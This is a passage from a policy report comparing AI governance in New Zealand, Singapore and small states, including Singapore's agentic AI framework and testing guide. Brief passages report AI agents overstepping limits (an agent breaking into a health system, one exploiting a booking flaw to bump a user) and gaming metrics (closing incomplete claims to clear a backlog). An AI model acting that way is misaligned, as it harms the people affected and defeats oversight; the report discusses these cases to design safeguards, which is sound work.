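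Emulation explains why New Zealand published an AI strategy. Reti told Cabinet that New Zealand was the only OECD country without one, and that it ranked 40th of 188 countries on one index of AI readiness and 35th of 36 on another. Many such indices give credit for having a strategy. Reti said publishing one was important "for the purposes of overseas rankings", and the paper calls the strategy "symbolically important" alongside the more practical business guidance. Ministers rarely admit this motive so openly. But a government moved mainly by emulation should copy early, and New Zealand was the last OECD country to publish a strategy, although being last may have created the pressure to do so.

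Competition and emulation are hard to separate as motives here, because ministers wanted a better ranking partly to attract investment. Reti's paper contains plenty of evidence for both, so a reader who looked for only one would probably overstate its role.

Ministers would probably prefer to explain the decision as learning from other countries. Collins wanted New Zealand to be a "fast follower", and the committee told the foreign ministry to advise on which international AI initiatives to join. It is sensible to wait for results before copying a new rule. But the papers do not evaluate how any foreign safeguard had performed or define the "acute risks" that would justify new regulation. At best, they show a plan to learn later. In October 2026, more than two years after the Cabinet decision, Seymour was still arguing that somebody in government should monitor developments abroad to make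 sure New Zealand was a fast follower.

There is almost no sign of foreign coercion. The OECD's reviews are mild pressure at most, and New Zealand's trade agreements require little on AI. MBIE published the 2025 paper without redactions, so it contains no hidden foreign demand, although a government might discuss such a demand elsewhere.

Domestic politics probably mattered too. ACT campaigns for less regulation, and Seymour is the minister for regulation. Yet the Labour-led government of 2020 also chose a voluntary charter, so the preference for guidance is older than the coalition. A shortage of officials does not explain the choice well, because MBIE wrote the 2024 paper with help from several other agencies and consulted 31 more. The government had trouble finding AI specialists, but it could have drawn on these agencies to draft a law if ministers had wanted one.

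### The case for an AI office

In July 2026, *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that Australia's new national AI agency had prompted calls for a similar body in New Zealand. On 9 September, Labour promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, with a senior minister in charge. Its *Making AI work for NZ* (New Zealand Labour Party, 2026) argued that National's approach left too many decisions to large technology companies. It also accused the government of pushing AI across the public service while cutting jobs, without being open about accountability, human oversight or long-term cost.

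Labour's office would coordinate policy across government and write standards. A person would have to remain accountable for any government decision that affected access to a service. Labour also promised an online safety regulator with a wider mandate than the one National had proposed, and said it would look for gaps in the law. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) reports that the office would use existing resources and that the party's technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, could not put a cost on the plan. An office without new money or powers of inspection might improve coordination but learn little about what agencies do.

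Labour wanted New Zealand to set AI rules on its own terms, but its leader, Chris Hipkins, made no apology for the similarities with Australia's plans. He argued that common rules would help firms that work in both countries. Australia's agency was only a few months old, so Labour could not have learned much from its results. Although Hipkins gave an economic reason, Labour was also copying the nearest bigger neighbour, as small American cities tended to do.

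A week later, several academics argued for an office or institute. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), a set of interviews for the Science Media Centre, the AI researcher Andrew Lensen argued that an institute like Australia's would leave New Zealand better prepared for present and future harms. He accepted that the country cannot control what happens overseas but thought it could govern AI better at home. *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the law lecturer Cassandra Mudgway, who warned against concentrating on the most advanced models when people were already suffering from sexual deepfakes. Alistair Knott, a professor at Lensen's university, thought New Zealand needed such a body to take a proper part in international discussions.

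The Greens went further on government use. Their October plan, as News Wire describes it, would:

- forbid fully automated decisions in public services if they could make a substantive difference to somebody's life
- publish registers of the AI systems that agencies use
- let people challenge AI-assisted decisions or opt out of them
- require audits of high-risk algorithms
- set up an AI office that would grow into an independent commission.

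The ban would not help the claimants in Wellington, because a caseworker still makes each decision. The register and the right to challenge would help them, because a claimant could find out about the ranking and object to it. These parts would also need the most staff, particularly if many people opted out and the agency had to keep a separate process for them.

National rejected the idea of a new body, preferring to spread the work across departments and be "fast followers of good practice". Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, told RNZ in October that the strategy was proportionate to the risks, and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios". In an earlier reply to Labour, Seymour said the Department of Internal Affairs contained an online safety regulator.

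Simmonds had a fair point about structure, since few of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied have a dedicated AI regulator. The reply about hypothetical harm is less convincing, because Mudgway's example was a harm that was already happening and the Privacy Commissioner complained that nobody had shown where existing rules fell short. Following other countries quickly also takes staff to read the foreign evidence, decide when it is good enough and persuade departments to act on it. Spreading that work across departments can leave nobody responsible for finishing it. Seymour's proposal for a person to watch developments abroad would meet part of this need at very little cost.

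### An election without a clear winner

The preliminary count of New Zealand's 7 November 2026 election gave the governing coalition a majority of two, but the coalition lost it in the final count on 27 November. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that National, ACT and New Zealand First together won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. National has 40 seats and Labour 36. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori could not form a government even with the support of the centrist Opportunity Party, so Labour's proposed AI office has no obvious route to becoming policy in this parliament.

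The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, needs the Opportunity Party to stay in power, though during the campaign he ruled out working with it. The party lists five demands it will insist on in coalition talks: lower prices, cleaner politics, a better health system, healthier oceans and a credible climate policy. None of them is about AI, so the party seems unlikely to make AI safeguards a condition of its support. It could still press for safeguards as a lesser request, and it has more bargaining power than any party that campaigned for an AI office.

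Luxon met Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, on 29 November for talks that his office called constructive. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reports that Wong did not rule out another election, which could bring the Labour and Green plans back into contention. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thinks a government is unlikely before the new year. Until one is formed, Luxon leads a caretaker government, which by convention leaves major new policies to its successor, and the 2025 strategy remains in place. Independent regulators can act in the meantime, as the Commerce Commission did when it published its AI guidance 11 days after the vote.

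## Why does Singapore write its own guidance?

Singapore has no general AI law either, but it publishes detailed frameworks, tests and standards for other governments to borrow, whereas New Zealand mostly adapted the OECD's principles. Singapore has enough officials to do this, and it sees a commercial reason to, because it wants to be a centre for AI business. AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026) reports the digital minister's view that people will not regularly rely on a technology they don't trust. Teo compared AI with civil aviation, which depends on hundreds of safety standards and would never have grown without them. The government also subsidises AI directly. According to *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, businesses will be able to claim a 400% tax deduction on AI spending in 2027 and 2028, up to a yearly cap of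 S$50,000.

Ministers think it is too early for a law, though one might also create trust. In February, a member of parliament asked whether Singapore would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and that it would update its policies as these matured. In July, the ministry added that voluntary guidelines give regulators useful feedback when they consider future policies (MDDI, 2026). Singapore is therefore using guidance partly to try out approaches before regulating. It is trying to produce its own evidence, while New Zealand's ministers planned to wait for evidence from abroad.

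### The frameworks of 2019, 2020 and 2024

Hagemann's *From Soft Law to Soft Power* traces the Model AI Governance Framework to a 2018 draft. Singapore released the first edition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019 and a second edition there a year later. Under both editions, companies should make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and put people's interests first. Both cover responsibility within the company, human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with customers.

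The advice on human involvement is the most practical part. A company rates how likely its system is to cause harm and how severe that harm could be, then chooses one of three arrangements. A person can make each decision with the system's help, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let it run alone. An online shop might let software recommend shoes unsupervised, but a hospital should not let it diagnose patients that way. The second edition added examples from companies, and a companion guide lets organisations assess themselves.

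By 2024 many companies were building products on general-purpose models that others had trained. The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, released that May, therefore covers the whole supply chain. Its nine areas include training data, incident reporting, security, independent testing and ways to show where content came from. It suggests that developers describe their models in a standard format, like the label on packaged food, so that a company buying one can see how the developer tested it and what its limits are.

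### What the agent framework asks for

An AI agent can plan a task over several steps and then act, for instance by changing a database or making a payment. At Davos on 22 January 2026, Teo launched a framework for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry. IMDA published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version.

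Suppose the benefits agency with twelve caseworkers replaces its ranking tool with an agent that reads claims, asks for missing papers and drafts decisions. The framework's four parts would apply roughly as follows:

| Part | What an organisation should do | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks upfront | Decide whether the task suits an agent, and give the agent only the tools and data it needs | Let the agent read claims and draft letters, but keep it out of the payment system |
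| Make humans meaningfully accountable | Allocate responsibility inside the organisation and in contracts, and require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Have a caseworker approve each refusal, and name the manager who answers for the agent |
| Implement technical controls and processes | Build in limits, test before launch, introduce the agent gradually and monitor it | Try to make the agent pay a claim, check that it can't, and start with one kind of benefit |
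| Enable end-user responsibility | Tell users what the agent can do and what data it can see, and train staff without letting their own skills decay | Tell claimants when they are dealing with an agent, and have caseworkers keep assessing some claims unaided |

IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it can decide what to do. An agent with access to the payment system could do serious damage even if it followed a strict procedure, while one that could only read files could do much less, even if it planned freely. IMDA also prefers limits built into the system to written instructions, because an agent may "forget" an instruction or an attacker may persuade it to ignore one. If the agency doesn't want the agent to make payments, it should give it no means of making them.

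Human approval can fail too, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. The May version therefore recommends monitoring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take. If a caseworker approved 400 refusals in a row at eight seconds each, the agency's records would show human oversight even though the caseworker had barely reviewed the cases.

The framework includes case studies from companies. Dayos, a software firm, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer later checks a sample. An engineer must approve its work on another 30%, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. A benefits agency could use the same criteria but should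 expect a different split, since a wrongly delayed claim is much harder to undo than a password reset. The companies chose to write about themselves, so their accounts are better as examples of method than as evidence that the method prevents harm.

### How AI Verify tests a system

AI Verify launched in 2022 to help companies check their systems against widely accepted principles. It combines process checks with technical tests. Since 2023, anyone can download the software for free.

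For a process check, an organisation answers questions about how it runs the system and lists its evidence. It might have to show who can switch the system off, or how it tells people they are dealing with AI. The technical tests cover fairness, robustness (whether small changes in the input alter the results) and explainability (which information influenced a result most). The user loads the model and a set of past cases with known correct answers, and the software produces a report. It runs on the user's own computers, so an agency need not send claimants' files abroad for testing.

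A fairness test on the original ranking tool could compare how often valid claims from different groups end up near the bottom of the list. For each group, the error rate is:

valid claims ranked too low / all valid claims

If the tool misplaced 40 of 500 valid claims from salaried workers (8%) and 30 of 100 from fishing crews (30%), the rate for fishing crews would be nearly four times as high. The software can calculate that gap, but the agency has to decide whether it is acceptable. The agency would also miss the problem if nobody had recorded which claimants work on boats.

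Small populations make such tests less reliable. If the agency had only ten past claims from fishing crews and the tool misplaced three, the measured rate would again be 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. A small country could need years to collect the 100 such claims that a large one might collect in a month. Free software does not solve this problem, so a small agency may have to read individual cases as well as run the test.

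The original technical tests suit models that sort or predict but are less useful for a chatbot that can give thousands of answers. Singapore has since published a separate starter kit for testing applications built on large language models.

### One set of tests, several rulebooks

A company that sells in several countries may have to show each customer that it follows a different framework. To reduce the repetition, Singapore has published mappings, also called crosswalks, which match AI Verify's items with similar ones in other documents. One covers the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Another covers ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The line below illustrates the idea. It pairs the documents by subject and is not copied from the published mappings:

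| AI Verify | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness: test whether results differ between groups | Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Control A.5.4: assess the system's effects on individuals and groups |

The Toronto company that sells ranking software could run one fairness test and give the report to both an American customer that uses NIST's framework and an auditor checking it against the ISO standard. A small ministry could ask for the same report without designing its own test.

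But a mapping shows only that documents cover the same subject, and they may require different amounts of evidence. In this example, an ISO auditor would ask how the company assesses all the system's effects on people, not just unequal error rates. The auditor would also look at how the company is run, while AI Verify's technical tests examine a particular system. A good report under any of the three doesn't prove that a product complies with the EU's AI Act.

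### What binds agencies, and what binds everyone

Companies can ignore the model frameworks without penalty, but government agencies must follow internal rules. In another July reply, MDDI (2026) said it requires agencies to use technical and contractual safeguards that match the sensitivity of the data they put into AI systems. An agency might therefore have to keep confidential files off a public chatbot or restrict what a supplier may do with them.

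These rules would help with one risk at the benefits agency, that claimants' files leak from a foreign company's servers. They would do less about an unfair ranking, which can happen even when the data is secure. The question to MDDI was only about data, so Singapore may have other internal rules on fairness. A citizen would have trouble finding out, and Singapore's main privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act, does not apply to public agencies.

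The government's technology agency, GovTech, is also building an internal register of the AI agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for each, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). This should help a minister find out who is in charge of a faulty agent, but a public algorithm register would also let claimants find out that the agent exists.

Singapore does pass binding laws on narrower problems. MDDI's replies cite four:

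- An amendment to election law restricts digitally generated or manipulated content that misrepresents candidates.
- The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police disrupt online scams, including those that use AI.
- The Workplace Fairness Act, not yet in force in July 2026, will require fair hiring and employment practices whether or not an employer uses AI.
- The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act gives victims of online harm new ways to get help. MDDI still called it "upcoming" in February.

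Only the election law is mainly about synthetic content, and it also covers manipulation without AI. The other three are existing law in the sense New Zealand's ministers meant, though Singapore has been quicker to add to it. None of the four gives someone waiting for a benefit a right to know about a ranking.

### Parliament keeps asking

Members of parliament asked repeatedly in 2026 when voluntary guidance might become compulsory. In May, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and did not say what would prompt the change. In July, Alex Yeo, from the governing party, asked about thresholds for regulating high-risk AI. MDDI said the decision depended on how an organisation used the technology, what harm it might do, and whether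 existing measures worked. When Cai Yinzhou asked about compulsory rules for agents in August, MDDI (2026) referred back to the July answer. MDDI (2026) did the same in September when asked about making its voluntary transparency guidelines for chatbots compulsory.

Those factors are sensible, but they set no threshold for when a recommendation becomes a duty. A hospital or bank could not use them to predict that change, and a patient could not use them to argue that it was due.

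The questions became more urgent after news that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health system in June. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. On 6 October Teo told Parliament that Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. No Singapore agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent. The next day Tan Kiat How, a junior minister, said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for agents and would keep reviewing the incident-reporting rules.

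When asked whether developers had to notify the authorities promptly, Tan Kiat How welcomed companies that took responsibility but said Singapore's own organisations had to protect themselves. That is realistic, since attackers can use openly available models and are unlikely to report themselves. But it also makes Singapore rely on the developer's goodwill if the agent belongs to a company like OpenAI. Some local operators face firmer demands. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026), a Business Times report, notes that sector regulators work with operators of critical services to decide which safeguards they need, voluntary or mandatory.

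### Three new initiatives

On 14 October IMDA announced a testing guide for agents, an accreditation scheme for testing firms and a cybersecurity taskforce. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) describes the guide's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, then keep monitoring and retesting.

The guide tells testers to examine everything an agent does during a task, not just the final result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have passed the agent. An agent at the benefits office could likewise make the monthly figures look excellent by closing claims with missing papers to clear the backlog.

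The accreditation scheme should help organisations that cannot judge a testing firm for themselves. The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, assesses each firm's technical ability, operations and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. A ministry abroad could also use the list to find a tester.

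Three of these firms already had ties to the agent framework. PwC Singapore and Knovel contributed case studies, and MDDI's launch statement quoted Resaro's co-chief executive praising it. A small country has few specialists to consult, so these ties do not show favouritism, but the shortage makes independence difficult even in Singapore. Publishing the testers' methods would let outsiders check their work.

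The taskforce includes more than 20 experts from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI, and should publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027. None of the three initiatives requires a company to test an agent before using it.

Singapore has been more ambitious abroad. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause and that institutions to set safeguards would help more. The plan includes common rules, testing standards and perhaps a new international body, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A month later the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for countries and companies to share lessons from serious AI incidents,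 according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

Singapore wants common international rules because it cannot, by itself, make a large foreign developer redesign a model. It can regulate its own hospitals, employers and agencies without other countries' help, and it keeps most of its domestic rules voluntary.

### Taking the framework to ASEAN

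The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, when Singapore hosted the region's digital ministers. Singapore led the drafting, and the guide closely follows Singapore's 2020 framework, with the same four areas of company practice and three levels of human involvement. ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025.

The guide is voluntary and aimed mainly at companies, though it also includes recommendations for governments. ASEAN works by consensus, and its members range from Brunei, with fewer than half a million people, to Indonesia, with more than 280 million, so they would have struggled to agree on a binding law. Members can still go further than the guide, as Vietnam did when it passed an AI law in December 2025.

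Hagemann sees Singapore's and Japan's frameworks growing into a regional system of connected expectations. Companies based in Singapore could then follow familiar practices in neighbouring markets. Writing guidance that others adopt also gives the city-state influence that its market could not. Brunei and Timor-Leste get a text they did not have to write alone, although it was originally based on the needs of a much richer country. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, and when it chairs ASEAN in 2027, it plans to promote international standards and common tools for testing agents.

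### Would it work without Singapore's government?

Recent events support part of the official case. The EU had to postpone its high-risk duties because technical standards were not ready, and MDDI gave a similar reason for not mandating safeguards. IMDA published a framework for agents in January and revised it within four months. Hagemann argues that voluntary rules make it easier to experiment and build agreement before a government legislates. Hagemann works for IBM, which sells AI, and an industry body that promotes self-regulation funded the paper. But Hagemann also accepts that voluntary rules can leave companies unsure of their long-term legal position and expose agencies to criticism for bypassing normal law-making.

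The weak point is enforcement. Cai also asked in February how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the framework. MDDI cited its guidelines and AI Verify in response but described no audit. In its replies to Parliament, it also hasn't said how many companies follow the frameworks or whether those that do cause less harm. If guidance is a trial run for regulation, somebody has to measure the results. The companies that volunteer for testing are also likely to be the more careful ones, so their experience may make regulators too optimistic.

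The lack of enforcement matters less for banks and government suppliers because they, like their counterparts in the United Arab Emirates and Japan, have good reason to follow guidance from a body with power over them. The government could also require its own agencies to test for unfair results and publish a register without waiting for a general AI law.

Other small states can copy Singapore's documents for free, but the system behind them depends on several organisations. IMDA writes the frameworks, a cybersecurity agency advises on attacks, GovTech experiments with agents, an AI safety institute studies advanced models, and the AI Verify Foundation accredits testers. The agent framework gives an example of how an organisation might divide responsibility among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. At an agency with twelve caseworkers, one person may have to do the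 work of the first three groups.

That agency could still block its agent from making payments, require a caseworker to approve refusals and count how often caseworkers disagree with the agent. These steps need a few decisions and a cooperative supplier. Running AI Verify needs someone who can prepare data and interpret the results. Keeping up with Singapore's revisions also takes time. A ministry that copied the agent framework in January 2026 would have had an outdated version by the end of May.

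## What do states with only a handful of officials do?

Some governments short of staff or money have written AI policies, while others have relied on data protection law or a single rule for broadcasters. The Cayman Islands, a rich British territory with 89,000 people and a small civil service, has written a policy, as has Rwanda, which has many more people and much less money. The Cayman policy was still awaiting final sign-off in March 2026, when a member of the territory's parliament asked when it would have an AI Act. The premier, André Ebanks, aimed to have a draft legal framework by the second quarter of 2027 but would not promise a date for a law, according to the Cayman Islands Parliament's *Parliamentary Question No. 83* (2026).

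### What four governments chose

| Place | Safeguard or policy | Who drafted it | Foreign model | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands (89,000 people) | AI policy for the civil service, awaiting sign-off in March 2026 | The civil service | None identified | Reviewers inside government |
| Barbados (about 280,000) | Data Protection Act, 2019 | The government | The EU's GDPR | A data protection commissioner |
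| Armenia (about 3 million) | Labels on AI content in broadcasts, 2026 | The high-tech industry ministry | None identified | The Television and Radio Commission |
| Rwanda (about 14 million) | National AI policy, 2023 | The ICT ministry and the utilities regulator, with outside advisers | None identified | First a planned office in the ministry, now a national agency |

The Cayman policy would bar any part of the civil service from buying, piloting or deploying an AI system before a joint review of its security, legality, use of personal data, risks and fit with other government systems. That is stricter than New Zealand's voluntary charter, under which agencies rate their own algorithms. Because the review would come before the contract, an agency could still reject the system. But Ebanks did not tell parliament how many people would carry out these reviews, and a claimant probably could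 not enforce an internal policy in court. The Government of Bermuda's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* covers consultants as well as employees, which matters where outsiders do much of a ministry's technical work.

Barbados has reported no AI strategy, according to the Caribbean AI Task Force's *Final Report* (2026). But it has a privacy law in force and someone to apply it, which many of its neighbours lack. Eleven of the 15 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) have passed data protection laws, but the task force lists a commissioner or working office in only three. St Vincent and the Grenadines passed a Privacy Act in 2003 and never brought it into force. Trinidad and Tobago's 2011 act is only partly in force and has no functioning regulator. Trinidad and Tobago still ranked 40 places above Barbados in a 2025 index of governments' readiness for AI. The index measures much more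 than legal protection, so a country can outrank another without having a regulator to handle complaints.

Armenia chose a narrow rule that requires broadcasters to label AI-generated content. Parliament approved it 67 to none, with a fine of 300,000 drams (roughly US$800), according to *Parliament approves mandatory AI content labeling law* (2026). The rule resembles the EU's disclosure duties, though this does not show that Armenia copied them. It needs no new regulator, but it does not cover software in a benefits office. In ARKA's *Armenia Focuses on Three AI Development Areas* (2026), a deputy minister says the country prefers quick, basic steps to long-term strategies. One drawback of that approach is the lack of a unified plan for using AI across government, which experts warn about in Digital Watch's *Armenia expands AI ecosystem through research, infrastructure and investment*.

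Rwanda had more outside help. The *National Artificial Intelligence Policy for the Republic of Rwanda* (2023), from the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, credits a German development programme, a non-profit called The Future Society and a Rwandan centre in the World Economic Forum's network. Advisers like these can bring ideas from many countries, so comparing the policy with any single foreign law would reveal little about its origins. The policy recommended setting up a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry during its first year, according to the OECD. The government has since decided to create a separate agency to govern AI and promote investment in it, according to Capmad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy*. Singapore's IMDA has a similar double role. Combining the roles saves staff, but an agency that has to attract AI companies may be slow to criticise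 them.

### What a readiness assessment covers

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology. It is meant to help them carry out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 of its members adopted. An assessment usually goes through these steps:

1. The government agrees to take part, and a lead researcher and a national team start work.
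2. The researcher answers a long questionnaire about the country's law, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are statistics and others are judgements.
3. The team consults officials, companies, academics and community groups.
4. The researcher drafts a report on strengths and gaps.
5. Participants check the draft at a validation workshop and propose recommendations.
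6. UNESCO publishes the final report, and the government decides what to do about it.

Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, reached the fifth step and then completed the assessment. Participants in its workshop told UNESCO that finding quantitative data was a key challenge. This problem is common in small states, where statistical offices may never have collected the data the questionnaire requires. The Maldives' report found gaps in infrastructure, regulation, capacity and public understanding, according to Corporate Maldives' *UNESCO Report Highlights Opportunities and Gaps in Maldives’ AI Readiness*. Such a broad list gives a ministry with two AI officials little idea of where to start.

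The assessment also leaves the government to write its own rules. Jamaica received its report at the start of April 2026 and planned to draft a national policy, according to Osbourne's *AI governance loading* (2026). The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI creating workforce and 'businesses of one'* (2026) reported that the policy was still in draft in mid-October, with public consultation due to begin within a month. Companies were already building AI into their operations by then.

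A readiness assessment also does not examine individual AI systems. It might reveal that a country has no rules for buying AI, but not that a ranking tool puts fishing crews at the bottom of the list. UNESCO has a separate ethical impact assessment for individual systems, but an agency has to find the staff to carry it out.

### Playbooks and roadmaps

IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) collects examples under four headings: skills and infrastructure, the development and use of AI, trust, and international cooperation. Singapore asked members of the digital branch of the Forum of Small States what they found difficult and what help they wanted, then worked with Rwanda to compile the answers. The playbook acknowledges feedback and contributions from 24 other countries.

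The playbook's examples can be hard to scale down. On training specialists, it describes Estonia's extra PhD scholarships and master's programme in data science and AI, and a Singaporean scheme that has trained 243,000 people, nearly three times the population of the Cayman Islands. The smallest of the 24 contributors is Brunei, with more than 400,000 people, so the playbook contains little direct experience from the tiniest administrations. IMDA calls it an initial "seed" for discussion and plans to update it. A ministry still has to choose among the examples, find out whether they worked and adapt them.

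UNESCO's *A.I. Policy Roadmap for the Caribbean* (2023) set out to raise awareness, identify priorities and support collaboration. In July 2026, the Caribbean AI Task Force gave more specific advice, recommending that CARICOM set minimum standards for transparency, risk classification and government purchases of AI, and let each state decide how to apply them. It also recommended testing AI systems on Caribbean languages and dialects before public bodies use them. This is a sensible addition to the imported rules, because speech and language models perform measurably worse on Caribbean English and Creoles.

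The Caribbean AI Task Force warns against "copy-paste governance", meaning rules that match global principles but that nobody has the resources to implement. It deliberately leaves budgets and detailed plans to the governments and institutions that would carry out its advice, which respects their authority but leaves the hardest work to the people with the least time.

Donors often provide more direct help. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) supported Mauritius's AI strategy and its accompanying ethical guidelines, according to TechAfrica News' *Mauritius Launches National AI Strategy and FAIR Guidelines* (2026). Fiji's government has talked with India about technical assistance on AI. Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026), in *Leading the Pacific Islands*, see Fiji's digital strategy for 2025–2030 as a move away from donor-driven projects. If they are right, Fiji will be better able to turn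 down help that does not address its own problems.

### Can a small state control what it buys?

Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, argues that three kinds of sovereignty collide when a small state buys AI. In the account given by Shareef, in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, they are:

- **Individual sovereignty:** a citizen can understand and contest an automated decision.
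- **National sovereignty:** the state can set its own digital policy without a foreign vendor capturing it.
- **Technical sovereignty:** the state can audit, verify and modify the systems running inside its borders.

"You cannot have all three at once," Shareef writes, giving the example of a tender that no vendor could meet. It asks for a biometric identity system that gives every citizen easy access, creates no capacity for surveillance, uses algorithms the state can fully audit, and costs less than half a million dollars.

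Some simple, useful systems can provide all three kinds of sovereignty. For example, the benefits agency could rank claims in a spreadsheet using a published points table, with extra points for dependent children or a lack of savings. The deckhand could check the score and dispute it, officials could inspect and change every rule, and no foreign supplier could withdraw the system. The ranking might be cruder than a trained model's.

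So the trade-off looks more like a budget constraint. In simplified form, a state can have all three if:

cost of explanation and appeal + cost of independence from the vendor + cost of auditing ≤ budget

More capable AI systems usually cost a government more to oversee. A government can depend less on one company by downloading an openly available model and running it on its own machines, but it then needs the machines and people to maintain them. With the largest models, money doesn't fully solve the problem even for big countries, because the developers themselves cannot reliably explain each answer.

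The imaginary tender has both kinds of difficulty. The state could get a better audit by paying more. Surveillance is harder to rule out, because a central database that can recognise every citizen can also help track them. A card that stores the owner's fingerprint and checks it without a central database would reduce that risk, but a lost card would be harder to replace.

Shareef (2026), in *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox*, a conference presentation, makes the more defensible claim that strengthening one kind of sovereignty "tends to weaken" another unless the state builds in compensating safeguards. The research behind it reviewed 14 strategies from small island states and consulted practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea. That is reasonable evidence that the trade-off is common, but it could not show that it is unavoidable. Shareef's five proposed requirements also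 assume that governments can soften it:

| Requirement | Proposed test | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Open decisions | Tamper-evident logs, which citizens can see within 24 hours | Possible soon |
| Human review | Half of reviews finished within 72 hours, by an officer who can overrule the system | Possible soon |
| List of suppliers and components | A file that software can read | The vendor's cooperation |
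| Notice of model changes | At least 30 days' warning, and a fairness gap of no more than five percentage points | Bargaining power |
| Control of data and models | Data stays in the country, and a third party holds a copy of the model | Regional cloud services and bargaining power |

Even the requirements the agency can meet soon add to its work. If one in ten of the 3,000 claimants in the backlog asked for a review, each of its twelve caseworkers would have 25 reviews to do.

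The ranking tool tested earlier with Singapore's software would clearly fail the fairness test, because it ranked 92% of salaried workers' valid claims high enough but only 70% of fishing crews'. However, there were only ten past claims from fishing crews, so each one changes their rate by ten points, and the tool could pass only by ranking exactly nine of the ten high enough.

A state can also learn a good deal about a system without seeing its code. Shareef describes a minister who must choose between a foreign company's closed cyclone model and no early warning. The weather office could compare the model's forecasts with past storms. The office would still depend on the company to keep the service running, which the contract would need to address.

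### Sharing a regulator

Shareef and the task force both want small states to pool their experts. If fifteen governments each have one official who spends half the week on AI, together they have the equivalent of seven and a half full-time staff, but the officials are probably all generalists. A joint body with the same number of full-time staff could employ a lawyer, a tester and a security specialist.

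Suppose ten states buy the same ranking software and a thorough assessment takes 60 working days. Ten separate assessments would take 600 days. If a joint team did the main assessment once and each state spent ten days testing the software on its own claims, the total would be 160 days. Most of the saving would disappear if every state bought a different product, so it helps to buy jointly too.

A regional reviewer is also less likely to be related to the head of the agency, which is an advantage in places where most people know each other. But a joint body could hire away the only person in a ministry who understands AI.

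Eastern Caribbean governments already share regulators in two ways. Six independent states and two British territories have a common central bank, which issues their currency and supervises their banks. Five of those states share a telecoms authority, which advises governments and drafts common rules, but each country issues its own licences. An AI body like the telecoms authority could publish assessments and model contracts for optional use by governments. An AI body with powers like the central bank's could order an agency to switch a system off, but ministers would be much more reluctant to create it.

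The Caribbean AI Task Force prefers to use an existing organisation, because policies are more likely to survive in institutions that outlast elections. Its suggestions include the regional telecoms union, the development bank and the crime and security agency. None was set up to inspect a benefits agency, so each would need new powers and new staff.

### Relying on another country's assessment

Drug regulation shows another way to share the work. Few small states can study a new drug's trial data and inspect the factory that makes it. Many instead use the findings of a large regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or the European Medicines Agency. The World Health Organization calls this reliance. The smaller authority gives significant weight to the larger regulator's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision.

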